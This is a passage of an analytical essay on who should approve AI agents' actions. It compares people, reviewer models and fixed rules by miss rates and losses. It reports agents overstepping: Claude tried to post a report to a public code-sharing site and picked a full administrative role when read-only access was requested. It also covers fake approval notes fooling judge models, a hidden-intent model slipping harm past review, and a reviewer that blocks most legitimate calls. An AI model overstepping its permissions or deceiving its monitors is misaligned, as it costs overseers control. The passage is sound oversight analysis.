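OpenAI's practice fits this reading. In May 2026, it described running Codex internally under requirements that users could not override. Codex ran in a sandbox, and a network policy blocked some destinations and required approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's Frontier product similarly gives each "AI coworker" its own identity and explicit permissions.

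The analogy is weaker when something goes wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with agents that work at unprecedented speed and scale, and that it is unclear how fines or social disapproval could be used against software. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action. If both figures describe the same organisations, at least 21% of them let agents act without sign-off and can't audit every action.

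Models are getting better at following a company's rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) tested agents on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Newer models have since replaced both, but the researchers doubt that such progress can give a company enough confidence when a single incident could cause severe damage.

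To justify giving an agent an employee's permissions, a developer would need to compare the agent with trained staff handling the same cases. The test should include many cases in which permission depends on what somebody agreed to, because such cases caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. It should also let attackers adapt to the model.

The test must also let the agent respond to refusals. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks with and without a small reviewer model. An attack succeeded only without the reviewer in 34 tasks and only with it in five. Ray takes those five as evidence that a refusal can change what an agent does next, which a test on recorded actions would miss.

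### Conditions that limit the damage

Without such evidence, a company can still look for decisions where a wrong approval would do little harm. Designers have proposed five conditions, each of which works in some cases but not others.

**The action can be undone.** A coding agent's edit to a project file meets this condition, and Claude Code already allows such edits without review. Publishing information does not meet it, because deleting a page doesn't recall copies that others have made. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to put the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Fokou's system saves a copy of whatever an action is about to destroy, but this doesn't help with a sent email or a change to another company's system.

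**The loss has a cap.** If a shop's payment system stops paying refunds at $1,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that to refunds in a day, even if the model approves every claim. Losses from access rights are harder to cap. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch, but if it hadn't, the loss would have depended on what the holder of that role did next.

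**The requester is not an adversary.** A developer who asks an agent to reorganise the developer's own code has little reason to deceive the reviewer, provided that the agent reads no outside material. A public support desk doesn't meet this condition. Ray tested 11 models as judges, and eight missed more harmful requests, by 20 to 60 percentage points, when a short note claimed an administrator's prior approval. The requests were bare instructions, so the effect on full tool calls may differ. The acting model must not be an adversary either. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

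**Attempts are limited.** A limit on refusals per paid order works fairly well for refunds. It doesn't help when the first attempt succeeds, as apparently happened in the Instagram takeovers, and it doesn't limit how many actions an agent takes in ordinary work. By Ray's calculation, if a task could include ten harmful proposals, a reviewer needs a miss rate of about 0.1% to keep the chance of any getting through below 1%. With 1,000 such proposals, the miss rate must be about 0.001%.

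**The model can only narrow what the rules allow.** This works for refunds if the rules already check the order record and the amount, and the model only looks for signs of fraud. It works poorly when refusing causes the harm, as when a model stops the rightful owner of a locked account from recovering it. One of Ray's reviewers cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A model that can only veto never has the final say, so this condition can't make its approval enough on its own.

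### Comparing approvers over a million actions

Suppose agents propose a million actions, 100 of which are harmful. A person who performed like Anthropic's testers would miss 86 of the harmful ones. A reviewer model would miss 11 if it performed as auto mode did on the commands those testers saw, or 17 if it performed as auto mode did on real overeager actions. A fixed rule would stop all the harmful actions it covers but no others.

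If the rule covers a share c of the harmful actions, it lets through a share 1 − c. It must cover more than 14% of them to do better than the person, more than 83% to do better than the model that misses 17%, and more than 89% to do better than the model that misses 11%.

Hong and colleagues examined the security and safety requirements for three agents. They judged that fixed checks could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for a customer-service agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical-records assistant, or 74% overall. Most of the enforceable requirements needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel it. Other requirements depended on interpretation, such as whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation.

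If harmful actions were spread evenly across those requirements, the customer-service rules would let through about 18 of every 100, the in-car rules about 6 and the medical rules about 40. The in-car rules would miss fewer than the model at either of its miss rates, and the medical rules would miss more at both. The customer-service rules would do about as well as a model that misses 17%. Real harm is unlikely to be spread so evenly, and a language model wrote the medical requirements. Coverage would probably be lower for general-purpose agents, such as coding agents, because it is harder to list in advance everything they might do.

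The size of the losses can change the ranking. In the table, the rule covers 74 of the 100 harmful actions. Each harmful action costs $100 in the third column. In the last column, one costs $1 million, as the loss of a live customer database might, and the other 99 cost $100 each. The person and the model are equally likely to miss any harmful action, whatever it costs.

| Approver | Harmful actions allowed | Loss if each costs $100 | Average loss if one costs $1 million |
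|---|---|---|---|
| Person who misses 86% | 86 | $8,600 | About $869,000 |
| Model that misses 17% | 17 | $1,700 | About $172,000 |
| Model that misses 11% | 11 | $1,100 | About $111,000 |
| Rule that covers the costliest action | 26 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Rule that doesn't cover the costliest action | 26 | $2,600 | $1,002,500 |

When all losses are equal, the model does better than the rule at either miss rate. When one loss is much larger, the rule is by far the best approver if it covers the action that causes that loss, and the worst if it doesn't. An engineer can often identify the worst action in advance, such as deleting the live database, even if nobody can list all the smaller mistakes.

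The model that misses 11% loses $111,000 only on average. It has an 11% chance of allowing the $1 million loss, a risk that could be unacceptable to a company that wouldn't survive that loss.

Requiring approval from both the rule and the model that misses 11% would let through about three harmful actions, which is 11% of the 26 that the rule doesn't cover. The true number is probably higher, since actions that are hard to write rules for may also be hard for a model to judge.

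The table leaves out the cost of blocking legitimate actions. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured in March, the reviewer would block about 4,000 legitimate actions. If every harmful action costs $100, the model that misses 17% prevents $8,300 of harm, so it is worth using only if each mistaken block costs less than about $2. A cost that low is plausible when the agent finds another way to do the task, but not when an engineer has to stop and resolve the block.
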